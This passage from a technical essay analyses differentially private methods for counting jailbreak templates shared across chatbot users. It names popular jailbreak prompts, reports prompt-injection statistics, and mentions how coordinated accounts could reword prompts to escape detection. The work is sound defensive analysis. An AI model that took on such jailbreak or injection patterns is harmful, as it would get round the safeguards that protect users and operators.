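*Lumberjack* improves on this baseline by starting in the middle of the tree. If a 500-character prefix is common, all its shorter prefixes are common too, so the search moves to longer ones. If it is rare, everything that begins with it is rare, so the search moves to shorter ones. Each person's data then enters about ten counts instead of 1,000.

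*BetweenCut* (Bao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a third possible answer for counts close to the threshold. When a prefix gets this answer, the algorithm labels everything above it common, and the prefix itself and everything below it rare, which settles the whole path. Only this answer uses privacy budget, and it can occur at most once on any path. The error then grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the tree's height, so word length hardly affects it.

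### Shared passages inside different prompts

All of these searches start from the first character, so a prefix tree would miss the match when somebody pastes a jailbreak below a paragraph of their own text. Finding the shared passage requires a search over substrings, which can start anywhere.

Bernardini, Bille and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Substring and Document Counting with Near-Optimal Error*, distinguish between counting every occurrence of a passage and counting the strings that contain it. Among the six strings "aaaa", "abe", "absab", "babe", "bee" and "bees", the passage "ab" occurs four times but in only three strings. A developer who wants to know how many people use a template needs the second count, because one person can raise the first by repeating the passage.

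The choice also affects accuracy. If ℓ is the maximum length of a text, counting every occurrence makes the error grow roughly in proportion to ℓ, because one person could replace a text of all a's with one of all b's and change the count of "a" by ℓ. Counting each text once, and allowing a small δ, reduces the growth to roughly √ℓ. Bernardini and colleagues prove that neither rate can be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

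Their algorithm is far too slow for chat logs because its running time grows with n²ℓ⁴. For a million users (n) with 3,000 characters each (ℓ), that is about 10²⁶ steps. *Fast and Optimal Differentially Private Frequent-Substring Mining* (Guo, Holland and Wu, 2026) reduces this to a little more than the time needed to read the data. In each phase, the new method doubles the length of the passages it looks for. Any piece of a common passage must itself be common, so the method builds longer candidates only from common shorter ones, and it drops a candidate as soon as its noisy count falls too low.

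The algorithm from Guo and colleagues is fast, but it doesn't solve the accuracy problem. It counts every occurrence and uses a δ of zero, so its threshold grows with ℓ/ε times several logarithmic factors. For 100 million users, prompts of 1,000 characters and ε = 2, the constants in their theorem give a guaranteed threshold on the order of a billion occurrences. Constants in such proofs are usually generous, and a careful implementation might do much better. The lower bound for such methods is about 2,300 occurrences here, multiplied by an unknown constant, so the range of thresholds a developer could expect in practice is very wide.

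## Sample-and-threshold counts: a general guarantee without noise

TrieHH publishes common words but not how many people use them. A developer tracking jailbreaks would want the numbers too, because a template that has spread from 500 users to 5,000 in a week is more urgent than one that has stayed at 500. In *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy*, Akash Bharadwaj and Graham Cormode of Meta prove that a random sample and a minimum count can protect people's privacy even when the numbers are published, again without noise.

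The developer includes each person in the sample independently with probability p and counts how many sampled people hold each item. The developer then deletes every count below τ and publishes the others unchanged. Readers can divide a published count by p to estimate how many people in the population hold the item. With p = 0.1 and τ = 20, a template that 1,000 people hold would appear with a count of about 100. The proof assumes that each person holds only one item.

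### How much one person can change a count

Suppose k people hold a template, including Maria. The probability that the sample contains exactly v of them is

k! / (v! (k − v)!) × p^v × (1 − p)^(k − v)

Without Maria there are k − 1 holders, and the same formula applies with k − 1 in place of k. Dividing one probability by the other cancels almost everything:

Pr[count is v, with Maria] / Pr[count is v, without Maria] = (1 − p)k / (k − v)

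Because people enter the sample independently, Maria has no effect on the counts of other templates, so this ratio measures everything the report reveals about her. With 1,000 holders and p = 0.1, the ratio is exactly 1 at the expected count of 100, and only 1.03 at a count of 130, more than three standard deviations higher. The privacy risk is greater for small groups. If 30 people hold a template and the published count is 20, the ratio is 2.7. At a count of 30, the denominator is zero because that count could not occur without her.

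For a guarantee of ε, the ratio must stay between e^(−ε) and e^ε. Its smallest value is 1 − p, which occurs when v is zero. The sampling rate must therefore satisfy p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε), which allows sampling up to 63% of people at ε = 1 and 9.5% at ε = 0.1. When the developer deletes a count, readers learn only that it was below τ. Li and colleagues' proof covers this case, and the ratio there also lies between 1 − p and 1.

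At the upper end, the ratio stays below e^ε as long as v is at most qk, where

q = 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − p)

With ε = 1 and p = 0.1, q is about 0.67. The bound therefore fails only if the sample happens to contain more than 67% of a template's holders, when it should contain about 10%. Even then, nothing leaks unless the count also reaches τ. With very few holders, the count can hardly reach 20. With very many, the sample can hardly contain two thirds of them. The worst case lies where the two conditions meet, at k = τ/q, or about 30 holders. A standard bound on coin tosses then gives

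δ ≤ exp(−(τ/q) · D(q‖p))

Here D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy:

D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how surprising it would be to see a proportion q when the true probability is p. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the chance that at least a fraction q of N tosses are heads is at most e^(−N·D). In this example D is 0.94 and N is about 30, so δ is at most e^(−28), or less than one in a trillion.

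### Choosing the threshold

Bharadwaj and Cormode also give a simpler formula that works for any ε up to 1. If the sampling rate is p = α(1 − e^(−ε)), then δ is at most e^(−Cτ), where τ is the threshold and C = ln(1/α) − 1/(1 + α). In their example, ε = 1 and α = 1/6, so p is 0.105, C is 0.935, and a threshold of 20 keeps δ below 10⁻⁸. This bound is much looser than the full theorem's because it has to hold for very small ε too.

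With the full theorem, a developer that samples 10% of people and wants δ to be at most 10⁻⁸ needs these thresholds:

| ε | Smallest threshold τ |
|---|---|
| 0.105 | 96 |
| 0.25 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 21 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 |

A threshold of τ = 21, one more than in the published example, is therefore enough for ε = 0.5. The required τ rises quickly for smaller values of ε, and at a 10% sampling rate no threshold can bring ε below 0.105.

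The developer could also keep the same threshold and draw a larger sample. Li and colleagues calculated δ directly from the binomial distribution instead of using a bound, and got 6 × 10⁻⁹ with 20% of people in the sample, a threshold of 20 and ε = 1. They also found that a threshold of 15 with a 5% sample protects people about as well as 22 with 10%, 35 with 20% or 60 with 40%. Since the threshold grows more slowly than the sample, a larger sample can pick up rarer items with similar privacy.

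Bharadwaj and Cormode define neighbouring datasets as differing in one person's value, but their appendix compares k holders with k − 1, as if someone had joined or left. If Maria's item changes from one template to another, two counts change, and the second change multiplies the ratio by at most 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.1, this raises ε only from 1 to about 1.1. If one person could add to many counts, the privacy loss would be much larger.

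### Why a fixed-size sample breaks the guarantee

Drawing a fixed number of people, m, is easier in many systems. Anyone who knows m can then subtract the sum of the published counts from it to get the exact number of sampled people whose items fell below the threshold.

Bharadwaj and Cormode use an extreme case to show how fixing the sample size weakens privacy. Suppose we sample exactly m of n people, and everyone holds the same template except possibly Maria, who may hold something unique. If her item is unique and she is sampled, the threshold removes it and the report shows a count of m − 1 for the template. If she holds the common template, the count is always m. A count of m − 1 therefore has probability m/n in the first case and zero in the second, so δ must be at least m/n. For a sample of 100,000 from a million people, that is 0.1. TrieHH can use fixed-size samples because it doesn't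 publish counts.

With independent sampling, the sample size in this example varies by about 300 people, which hides whether one person is missing. The developer must also keep the actual size secret, because publishing it would allow the same subtraction, and there is no noisy base mechanism here to limit what that reveals.

A developer with central logs can flip a weighted coin for every account. If the data is on users' phones instead, contacting every phone would take a lot of communication, so Bharadwaj and Cormode suggest contacting slightly more than m phones, for example m + 10√m, and letting each flip its own coin. For m = 100,000, the server would contact about 103,200 phones, and each would take part with a probability of about 97%. A phone that doesn't take part can send a unique value, such as a hash of its identifier. The server can't distinguish this value from a genuine rare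 item, and the threshold removes it.

This doesn't quite match the sampling in the theorem. The number of participants varies by only about 55 people instead of 300, so the proof doesn't carry over exactly. A spread of 55 would still hide one missing person in the example above, but a developer should flip a coin for everybody if it can.

### How accurate the counts are

The method can't report an item that nobody holds. It can miss a common one, but rarely does. If the sample should contain w holders of an item on average, the chance of missing it is at most

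exp(−(w − τ)² / (2w))

For an item held by 1,000 people out of a million, with p = 0.1 and τ = 20, w is 100 and the bound is e^(−32), or less than one in ten trillion.

The published numbers still contain sampling error. The bound in *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* implies that the estimate for an item with 3,000 holders is within 32% of the true count, except with a probability of about one in 11,000. The bound is pessimistic, since the standard error is only about 5.5%. Published estimates near the threshold are too high on average. For example, an item with 200 holders appears only when the sample contains at least 20 of them, so its published estimate is never below 200.

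### The experiments against noisy methods

Bharadwaj and Cormode tested the method on a simulated population of a million people, each holding one item. Some datasets used the words of Shakespeare's complete works, sorted into a fixed number of buckets, and others used two artificial distributions. The researchers varied ε from 0.1 to 1, kept δ at 10⁻⁸ and τ at 20, and repeated each test ten times. The main results covered histograms with 64 to 16,384 buckets.

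They compared sample-and-threshold with three noisy methods:

- a trusted server adds Laplace noise to every count
- each device adds enough noise to protect itself even from the server
- each device adds a little noise, and an intermediary shuffles the messages so that the server can't tell who sent which (the "shuffle model")

The local method's error was often too large to fit on the charts. Sample-and-threshold had less error than the shuffle method at small ε, and it often beat the Laplace method, especially with small ε and many buckets. With 256 buckets, it found almost all of the tenth with the highest counts. It did worse than the Laplace method on Shakespeare's words with many buckets, because often fewer than 10% of the buckets passed the threshold.

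Sample-and-threshold probably beat Laplace noise because of how the paper set up the comparison. Each noisy method had to reach the full ε on the sample itself, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting for amplification. At ε = 0.1, the paper's settings sample about 1.6% of people. By the amplification theorem, the Laplace method could then run at ε = 2.03 on the sample and still have ε = 0.1 overall, with about a twentieth of the noise. For an item with 10,000 holders, the sampling error is about 790 people for either method. Laplace noise adds an error of about 890 if the method runs at ε = 0.1 on the sample, but only 44 if it runs at ε = 2.03. The noisy method was therefore at its greatest disadvantage at small ε, where sample-and-threshold did best.

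They compare methods on a sample because, they argue, a server collecting data from phones can contact only a few of them anyway. They mention that Google trained its Gboard keyboard with batches of 200 phones. In that setting every method has the same sampling error, and not having to add noise is convenient. A developer with central logs can count everyone, which is far more accurate even with noise added. For an item with 1,000 holders, a 10% sample gives an error of about 95 people, compared with about 1.4 for the noisy full count at ε = 1.

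### TrieHH++ and the cost of voting in rounds

TrieHH++ builds the same tree of prefixes as TrieHH but publishes a count with each prefix. Every round is a separate sample-and-threshold histogram with a fresh sample. If each round has a guarantee of (ε, δ), L rounds together have one of (Lε, Lδ). Ten-letter words take ten rounds, so for a total ε of 1, each round can have an ε of only 0.1. With α still at 1/6, the share of people in each sample drops from 10.5%, the share for a single round with an ε of 1, to 1.6%.

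As in TrieHH, voting in rounds keeps a sentence that only Maria wrote from reaching the server in full, but the formal guarantee does not account for this protection. The rounds weaken the guarantee because Maria's word can affect a new set of counts each time. Counting complete items in a single round uses one ε and one δ, so a developer that already stores the prompts has no privacy reason to use multiple rounds.

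Rounds are more useful when the strings are the digits of a number, because each prefix then stands for a range and the tree of counts can give medians and other percentiles. For a million people and ten rounds, each with ε = 1 and τ = 10, Bharadwaj and Cormode estimate an error of about one percentage point in a value's rank. They note that the method is poorly suited to sums and averages, because it needs many people to hold exactly the same value.

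### Earlier work on suppressing rare values

Census offices have long published random samples of their records. In *When Random Sampling Preserves Privacy* (2006), Chaudhuri and Mishra found that the privacy risk of releasing such a sample unchanged comes from rare values, which they define as those held by at most about 1/ε people, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a dataset has no rare values, including each person with probability up to ε gives, with high probability, a privacy loss of the same order as ε.

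Real data usually has many rare values. In *Privacy Protection from Sampling and Perturbation in Survey Microdata*, Shlomo and Skinner (2012) considered a population of one million and 16 yes-or-no questions, which allow 65,536 combinations of answers and average about 15 people per combination. Even at ε = 1/3 and a very lax δ of 1/3, the theorem requires at least 78 people in every combination that appears in the sample. They call these conditions "severe".

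They also doubt that the worst case matters much for a national survey, since nobody is likely to have exact information on everyone in the country except one person. This objection is reasonable for a census but weaker for a chatbot, where an attacker can create the other accounts that share a template.

Deleting rare values makes the conditions much easier to meet, but the developer has to sample first. Suppose it instead deletes every template with fewer than 50 users from the full logs, then publishes a 10% sample of what remains. If Maria is the fiftieth user, the template survives and has a 99.5% chance of appearing in the sample. Without her, it never appears. Sampling first makes it uncertain whether the template reaches the threshold. Li and colleagues point out that Chaudhuri and Mishra's result suggests sampling last, but that sampling first gives much better protection.

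Li and colleagues analysed essentially the same procedure as sample-and-threshold, including the published counts, a decade before Bharadwaj and Cormode. They put more emphasis on how records become countable items, which their theorem requires to follow a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the data. In their example, a town has only one resident worth more than $10 million. If software groups this person with at least 19 others and publishes their net worth as "$900,000 to $35 million", everyone learns that the richest resident is in the data and has $35 million. This happens even though the group is large enough, because one person's wealth determined its label.

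The same thing could happen with misuse patterns. A language model that describes a group of similar prompts could include a detail from just one of them, and a high count next to the description would not protect the person who wrote that prompt. Li and colleagues allow the rule to depend on the data if a differentially private method chooses it, and that method's ε then adds to the total.

The advice to draw a new sample for each report applies even when the second report has enough noise to be differentially private on its own. Suppose the first report says whether men outnumber women in the sample, but gives the opposite answer if Maria is in it. In a balanced population, both answers are about equally likely, so the report reveals almost nothing about her. If the developer then publishes a noisy percentage of men in the same sample, readers can usually work out the correct answer and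 compare it with the first report to tell whether Maria is in the sample. The noisy percentage removes the uncertainty that protected the first report.

*Crowd-Blending Privacy* (Gehrke, Hay and colleagues, 2012) proves that a broader class of methods becomes differentially private when run on an independent random sample. These methods must ensure that each person either is interchangeable with at least k − 1 others in the data or has almost no effect on the output. A histogram without its small counts meets this requirement, because people in the same large group are interchangeable and the threshold removes everyone else. For the histogram, the paper's formula simplifies to ε = ln(1/(1 − p)), the smallest ε that Bharadwaj and Cormode's condition allows at sampling rate p. The theorem leaves a constant in δ unspecified, so a developer can't use it directly to choose a threshold.

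Their theorem also allows some imperfections in the sampling. Most people's probabilities of inclusion may differ slightly, and a few people may have any probability of inclusion, even if an attacker knows whether they are in the sample. If the whole sample leaks, crowd-blending still provides some protection, since the output reveals only what at least k people share. Gehrke and colleagues argue that such information is "non-sensitive" because so many people share it. This argument is less convincing for misuse, since a person may well want to hide that they used a jailbreak even if thousands of others did too.

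## A worked design: counting jailbreak templates among ten million users

This hypothetical design is for a developer whose chatbot has ten million users and who wants a list of the jailbreak templates that many of them share. The figures are new calculations from the published theorems, not measurements of a working system. The guarantee for each person is ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, which keeps δ below one divided by the number of users, as the stricter convention requires. Each person adds at most one item to the counts. Most people have many conversations, so the design needs a rule for choosing among them.

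### Making conversations countable

Before the developer can count jailbreak templates, software has to turn each conversation into an item that can match items from other users' conversations. This step affects the results at least as much as the privacy method does.

The simplest item is an exact hash of the full text, which matches only identical copies. Exact matching still finds some templates. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) released about a million conversations from people who had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT, and many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of prompts circulating online. But people who copy a template usually add their own request, so their messages have different hashes.

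A hash also gives much less privacy than it seems to. It is hard to reverse, but someone who gets hold of Maria's hashed prompts and suspects that she asked "how do I hide my drinking" can hash that sentence and look for a match. Jailbreak templates are even easier to guess, since people post them online. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from testing guesses, but not staff who have the key. The developer should therefore protect hashed logs as carefully as readable ones.

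Normalising the text first makes the match less sensitive to formatting. A program can put everything in lower case, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and keep only the opening. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes removing duplicates from two collections of jailbreak prompts by comparing their first 120 normalised characters, which left 257 templates. An opening is a good key when the slot for the request comes last, as it does in "Dev Mode v2". *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was the most popular jailbreak on the sharing site JailbreakChat on a day in June 2023. Like a prefix search, this method misses copies that begin with a greeting or a reworded opening.

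Piet and colleagues use a language model to separate the jailbreak from the harmful request that comes with it. Counting only the jailbreak would handle slots anywhere in the text but not paraphrases, and it takes at least one model call per prompt.

If a model labels each conversation with a technique from a fixed list, such as role play or a harmless-sounding context, a reworded prompt should get the same label as the original. The developer then learns how many people use each technique, but not which template they copied, and a new technique is counted under "other". One label per person may also be too few. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that annotators gave most of the jailbreak attempts in its data several labels, because people combine techniques. Giving every combination its own label would split the counts too finely, since twenty techniques allow about a million combinations.

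A model can instead write its own labels, which lets it describe techniques that nobody has listed. But it may call the same technique "unrestricted persona" in one conversation and "role play without rules" in another, so the paraphrase problem returns in the labels. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a system that merges such labels. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the tactics in jailbreak prompts, and software grouped them into about 5,700 clusters using their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The method is sensible for studying a public collection of jailbreaks, but on private logs it causes a problem for the differential privacy guarantee.

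### Reading one person's data at a time

The privacy proofs assume that adding Maria's data changes one count by one. This is true if her item depends only on her own conversations, but it may not be if the software compares people with each other before it counts them.

Suppose the software merges two clusters when a prompt lies between them. Each cluster has 60 people, and the cutoff for appearing in the report is 100, so the report shows neither. Then Maria's prompt, which lies between them, is added. The clusters merge into one of 121 people, which the report shows. Maria has changed a count by 61, and noise that could hide a change of one person will not hide a change that large.

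To avoid this, the developer can build the clusters in advance from public jailbreaks and assign each private conversation to the nearest one. For prompts far from every cluster, the item can still be a normalised opening or a model-written label. The model that writes the labels must also process each person's prompts separately. If its input includes other users' prompts, or the labels it gave them earlier, Maria's prompt can change other people's labels. Training the labelling model on the logs has the same effect, unless the training is differentially private.

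This protection works even if a label contains personal details. If the model writes a label that mentions Maria's employer, almost certainly no one else will have the same label, and the cutoff will remove it. The protection comes from counting labels that the model wrote separately, so a detail can reach the report only if the model wrote the same label for many different people.

### Adding noise and a cutoff

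The noise-free designs follow from the sample-and-threshold theorem. The alternative is noisy threshold release, in which the developer adds random noise to each count and publishes only the counts that pass a cutoff. This is one method of partition selection, the problem of deciding which items from an open-ended list are safe to publish. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) traces the method to work from 2009 on releasing web search queries, a problem very similar to this one.

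The developer counts only the templates that users have written and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count. Since one person changes one count by one, this noise limits the change in any output's probability to a factor of e^ε. But it doesn't protect Maria if she is the only person who has written a template. The template's text could never appear in the report without her data, so differential privacy requires that it appear with probability at most δ when her data is included.

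This determines the cutoff T. Maria's template has a true count of 1, so it appears only if the noise is at least T − 1. Laplace noise of scale 1/ε exceeds a positive number t with probability ½e^(−εt). Setting ½e^(−ε(T − 1)) equal to δ and solving for T gives

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, T is 18.7. A template with 19 users has a 62% chance of appearing in the report, and one with 25 users has a 99.9% chance.

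The developer needs the cutoff only to find templates it doesn't already know about. If the labels come from a fixed public list, it can skip the cutoff and publish a noisy count for every label, including those that nobody used, so a label's presence in the report reveals nothing. The typical error is then about 1.4 people, and δ is zero.

No other method could find much rarer templates with the same guarantee. Harrison and Manurangsi describe the best possible rule for one item per person, which generalises an earlier result for ordinary (ε, δ) privacy. A template with no users must have no chance of being in the report, so a template with one user can have a chance of at most δ. Each further user can multiply the chance by e^ε and add δ, until the chance gets close to a half. After that, the limit on how fast the chance of being left out can fall becomes the stricter one. With these settings,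 the chance of being in the report reaches 38% at 18 users and 77% at 19. Laplace noise gives 24% and 62% at the same counts.

The optimal rule outputs only whether a template passes. The Laplace version also outputs a noisy count, without weakening the privacy guarantee. For a developer who wants to know how fast a jailbreak is spreading, the count is probably worth the slightly lower chance of detection.

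### Comparing the designs

Noise can also go on the counts from a sample. By the amplification theorem, the base mechanism may then be weaker than the overall guarantee. The formula in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* for working backwards from the overall ε is

ε_base = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/p)

This gives a base ε of 2.90 for a 10% sample and 5.15 for a 1% sample. The base δ can be δ/p, which is 10⁻⁷ for the 10% sample and 10⁻⁶ for the 1% sample. With these values, the formula for T gives cutoffs of 6.3 and 3.5 sampled people, respectively.

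Dividing each cutoff by the sampling rate gives the approximate detection size. A template used by that many people has about a 45% to 55% chance of appearing in the report. The exception is the design that adds noise to the count of all users, where rounding the detection size up to 19 people raises the chance to 62%.

| Design | People whose data the software processes | Cutoff | Detection size |
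|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample, no noise | 100,000 | 6 | 600 |
| 10% sample, no noise | 1,000,000 | 14 | 140 |
| 1% sample, with noise | 100,000 | 3.5 | 355 |
| 10% sample, with noise | 1,000,000 | 6.3 | 63 |
| Everyone, with noise | 10,000,000 | 18.7 | 19 |

Avoiding noise makes the search less sensitive. At a 10% sampling rate, a template must have more than twice as many users to show up without noise as with it, and about seven times as many as when the developer adds noise to a count of all users.

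The noise-free cutoffs are slightly higher than they need to be because they come from a bound on the binomial distribution. *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* mentions that the exact distribution gives a better result. Calculating the tails exactly lowers the cutoffs from 14 to 12 and from 6 to 5, and lowers the detection sizes to 120 and 500. This doesn't change the order of the designs.

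Drawing a larger sample doesn't help much either. Under the theorem's bound, the noise-free detection size is lowest, at about 110 people, when the developer samples 20% to 30% of users. Above 30%, the cutoff has to rise faster than the sample grows. At a rate of 40%, the cutoff is 49 and the detection size is back up to about 120.

Sampling still saves computing and keeps most people's conversations out of the analysis, but how much this matters depends on how the developer prepares the conversations for counting. Hashing or normalising a prompt takes almost no computing, so there is little reason to do it for only some users. If a language model has to read each conversation, the savings from a 1% sample may justify a detection size of 355. In that case, the developer should still add noise to the sampled counts, because leaving it out saves almost no computing and raises the detection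 size to 600.

These detection sizes don't depend on the total number of users. At the same ε, δ and sampling rate, the developer of a chatbot with 100 million users would also need about 140 people to share a template in order to detect it. A bigger developer can therefore find templates used by a smaller fraction of its users. If it wants a smaller δ to match its larger user base, the cutoffs rise only slowly, since they depend on the logarithm of δ. If it counts everyone and adds noise, making δ ten times smaller raises the cutoff by 2.3 people.

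### A new report every week

A yearly report would help little against jailbreaks that spread within days. But weekly reports at ε = 1 each add up to ε = 52 over the year, which puts no meaningful limit on privacy loss.

Alternatively, the developer can keep the yearly total at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ and divide both equally among the reports. The detection sizes then rise:

| Design | One report a year | Four reports | Fifty-two reports |
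|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample, no noise | 600 | 900 | 5,500 |
| 10% sample, no noise | 140 | 390 | not possible |
| 1% sample, with noise | 355 | 530 | 1,700 |
| 10% sample, with noise | 63 | 135 | 1,100 |
| Everyone, with noise | 19 | 77 | 1,130 |

At a weekly ε of 1/52, the noise-free theorem allows a sampling rate of at most 1 − e^(−ε), or 1.9%, which rules out a 10% sample without noise.

With noise, a 10% sample now does as well as a count of everyone. Because the weekly ε is much smaller than the sampling rate, amplification makes up for nearly everything that sampling loses. (The sample does slightly better here because its base mechanism can use a larger δ.) The developer could therefore cut the cost of a weekly report by 90% without losing sensitivity. But with a fresh 10% sample each week, the software would still process 99.6% of users at least once over a year.

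For noisy reports, adding up the weekly privacy losses overstates the loss for the year. With more exact accounting, the developer can count everyone each week, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 38 people, set the cutoff at about 240, and stay within ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ for the year. Harrison and Manurangsi designed their optimal rule for repeated reports like these, and it releases more items than Gaussian noise does when the developer doesn't need the counts. The noise-free design benefits less from better accounting, because its theorem gives only a worst-case ε for each run.

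The developer can partly offset the higher cutoffs by having each weekly report cover more than the past week. Because the guarantee covers everything a person has written, a weekly report on the past three months loses no more privacy than one on the past seven days. More people will have used a template in three months than in one week, so slow-spreading templates are more likely to reach the cutoff. But each person still contributes only one item, so an old jailbreak may be counted instead of a new one.

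### How many people share a jailbreak

Whether a detection size of 19 or 600 is good enough depends on how many people use the same template. Developers publish little about this, so most of the evidence comes from public datasets.

Zhao and colleagues counted the users of the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in WildChat. The conversations came from 204,736 internet addresses over about thirteen months. The last column scales the number of users up to ten million:

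| Prompt | Times used | Users | Users per ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 25,900 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 14,400 |
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 10,300 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 4,300 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 3,500 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 2,700 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 2,200 |

The seven prompts would probably be rarer on the developer's chatbot than in WildChat. WildChat didn't require an account, which may well have attracted people who wanted to try things they wouldn't do under their own name, and two automatic filters flagged over 10% of its user messages as toxic. At WildChat's rates, all seven prompts would easily appear in a single report on the whole period, whichever design the developer used. If each prompt were ten times rarer, JailMommy would still have 220 users, which is enough for every design except the two that use a 1% sample.

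Weekly reports would detect fewer of the prompts. If people had used the prompts evenly over the thirteen months, and each person in only one week, Do Anything Now would have had about 470 users a week and JailMommy about 40. Only Do Anything Now and NsfwGPT would pass the weekly cutoff of 240. This estimate is pessimistic because real use comes in bursts and many people return to the same prompt, but it shows why a longer look-back period is useful.

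The WildChat figures also show why the developer should count people instead of messages. Narotica was used most often, but more than twice as many people used Do Anything Now. Repetition dominates a later, larger release of WildChat. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that a filter for repeated seven-word sequences cut the English part from 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830. Software probably produced much of this repetition. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in that dataset, links them to programs sending identical templates, and uses only the conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of them. The number of distinct internet addresses also spiked, so counting addresses would not have solved the problem.

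More recently, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources for prompt injections, which are hidden or visible instructions meant to take control of AI systems that read the page. They confirmed 15,387 injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, while 144 appeared only once. Misuse prompts in chats may well follow a similar pattern, with almost everyone copying a few templates and many other templates never being copied.

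The number of copies is again a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Khodayari and colleagues list the ten templates that appear on the most pages. One, a request for a story, appears 1,463 times but on only two hosts (a host here is roughly one website). Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appears 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. If each host counted as one person, only two of the ten templates would reach even the smallest detection size, 19, because the other eight each appear on 15 hosts or fewer.

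Attempts to jailbreak chatbots are common among ordinary users. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused, often out of curiosity or for fun. Among ten million similar users, that would be about 2.5 million people. This is a broad definition of jailbreaking, and many of them probably only rephrased the question. Attempts like these, which share no template, would be counted only if the developer used broad labels.

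Templates that spread have far more readers than authors. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found 803 accounts that had posted jailbreak prompts on the sites it studied, and only 28 that kept posting them for over 100 days. The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). If one in 1,600 of them had copied the same template into the developer's chatbot, it would have reached the detection size of 140. With noise on everyone, one in 12,000 would have been enough. Bans like this may push people into smaller private groups, where a template could stay below the cutoff for longer.

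### Misuse by very few people

The design will almost certainly miss a template that only five people use, even if they use it for something terrible. With noise added to counts over all users, the chance that such a template appears in the report is about one in two million. Even the optimal rule gives a chance of less than one in a million. For a template used by ten people, the limit is about one in 8,000. These limits apply to any method with this privacy guarantee, because protecting Maria's unusual but innocent questions means hiding all rare prompts, whatever they contain.

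Rarity also doesn't measure how much harm a prompt could do. The seven prompts in WildChat were common partly because they served popular purposes, and 88.5% of the toxic user messages in the dataset were sexual, according to one of the two filters. Someone who wants help with a serious attack has good reason to write their own prompt and keep it secret. A frequency count would miss single-purpose jailbreaks, which Piet and colleagues expect people to use less often than general ones because each takes effort to write and can't be reused for another request.

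The developer therefore also needs filters that check each conversation separately. Piet and colleagues built one that can detect a jailbreak without earlier examples of it. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines it with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts, which is a lot of false alarms for a large chatbot, but it caught some new types of attack that an ordinary trained detector missed. The developer can also train its filters on templates found in the frequency report, which helps because detectors go out of date. In the same study, a detector trained on one month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

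A small group can still be detected if it uses many accounts. The rival laboratories that collected Claude's answers spread their prompts over hundreds of coordinated accounts. If normalisation had reduced the variations to one template, and each account counted as one person, 300 accounts would have been enough for the template to show up in a single report from either of the 10% samples or from a noisy count of everyone. A 1% sample would probably have missed it. The operators could also have avoided detection by having a language model reword the prompt for every account, in which case only a label based on meaning would have grouped the accounts.

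## Heavy users, multiple accounts and samples aimed at suspicious chats

The worked design samples people and counts one item for each, but a chat log is a list of conversations, so it is easiest to sample conversations. If each conversation has a 1% chance of being drawn, the sample will include at least one from a person with 300 conversations about 95% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. For someone with 75 conversations, the median in Zaman and Hoque's data, the chance is 53%.

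### Why sampling conversations does little for heavy users

Suppose Maria has 300 conversations and the base mechanism has ε = 1. Her protection depends on whether the developer samples conversations or people, and on whether the noise is large enough to hide all 300 conversations or only one.

| Drawn at a rate of 1% | What the noise can hide | ε for everything Maria has written |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | One conversation | 5.1 |
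| Conversations | Everything she has written | 0.97 |
| People | One conversation | 295 |
| People | Everything she has written | 0.017 |

If the noise hides one conversation and the developer samples conversations, the amplification theorem lowers ε to 0.017 for each conversation. Maria's 300 conversations add up to an ε of 5.1, and adding ε this way is called group privacy. δ grows even faster. By a formula in Fang and Yi (2024), *Privacy Amplification by Sampling under User-level Differential Privacy*, a δ of one in a hundred million for each conversation becomes about one in 10,000 for Maria.

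Adding enough noise to hide everything she has written doesn't restore the benefit of sampling. The proof of the theorem still works, but p is now the chance that the sample contains any of her conversations, which is 95%, so sampling lowers ε only from 1 to 0.97.

Sampling people but adding too little noise is the worst combination. Maria rarely enters the sample, but when she does, all 300 of her conversations enter together. She gets the full privacy benefit of sampling only if the developer samples people rather than conversations and adds enough noise to hide everything each person has written.

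Earlier amplification theorems covered single records, in effect assuming that each person has only one. Fang and Yi prove that the same formula holds for all of a person's records together if the developer samples each person independently and the base mechanism protects everything that person contributed. Most of their paper is about the harder problem of records that belong to several people.

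### Records with several owners

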